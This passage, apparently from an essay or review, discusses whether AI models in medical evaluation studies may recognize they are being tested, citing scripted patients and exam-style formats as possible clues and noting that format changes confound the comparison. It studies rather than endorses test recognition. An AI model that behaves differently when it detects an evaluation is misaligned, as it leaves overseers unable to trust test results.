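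The same doubt applies to the medical studies. In their baseline runs, Hua and colleagues didn't tell the models or hint that they were being evaluated, but a scripted patient may still sound different from a real one. The exam format that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined gives much stronger clues, with its lettered options and its ban on asking questions. Their experiments can't show how much of the difference between formats came from models recognizing a test, because changing the format also changed how the models had to answer.
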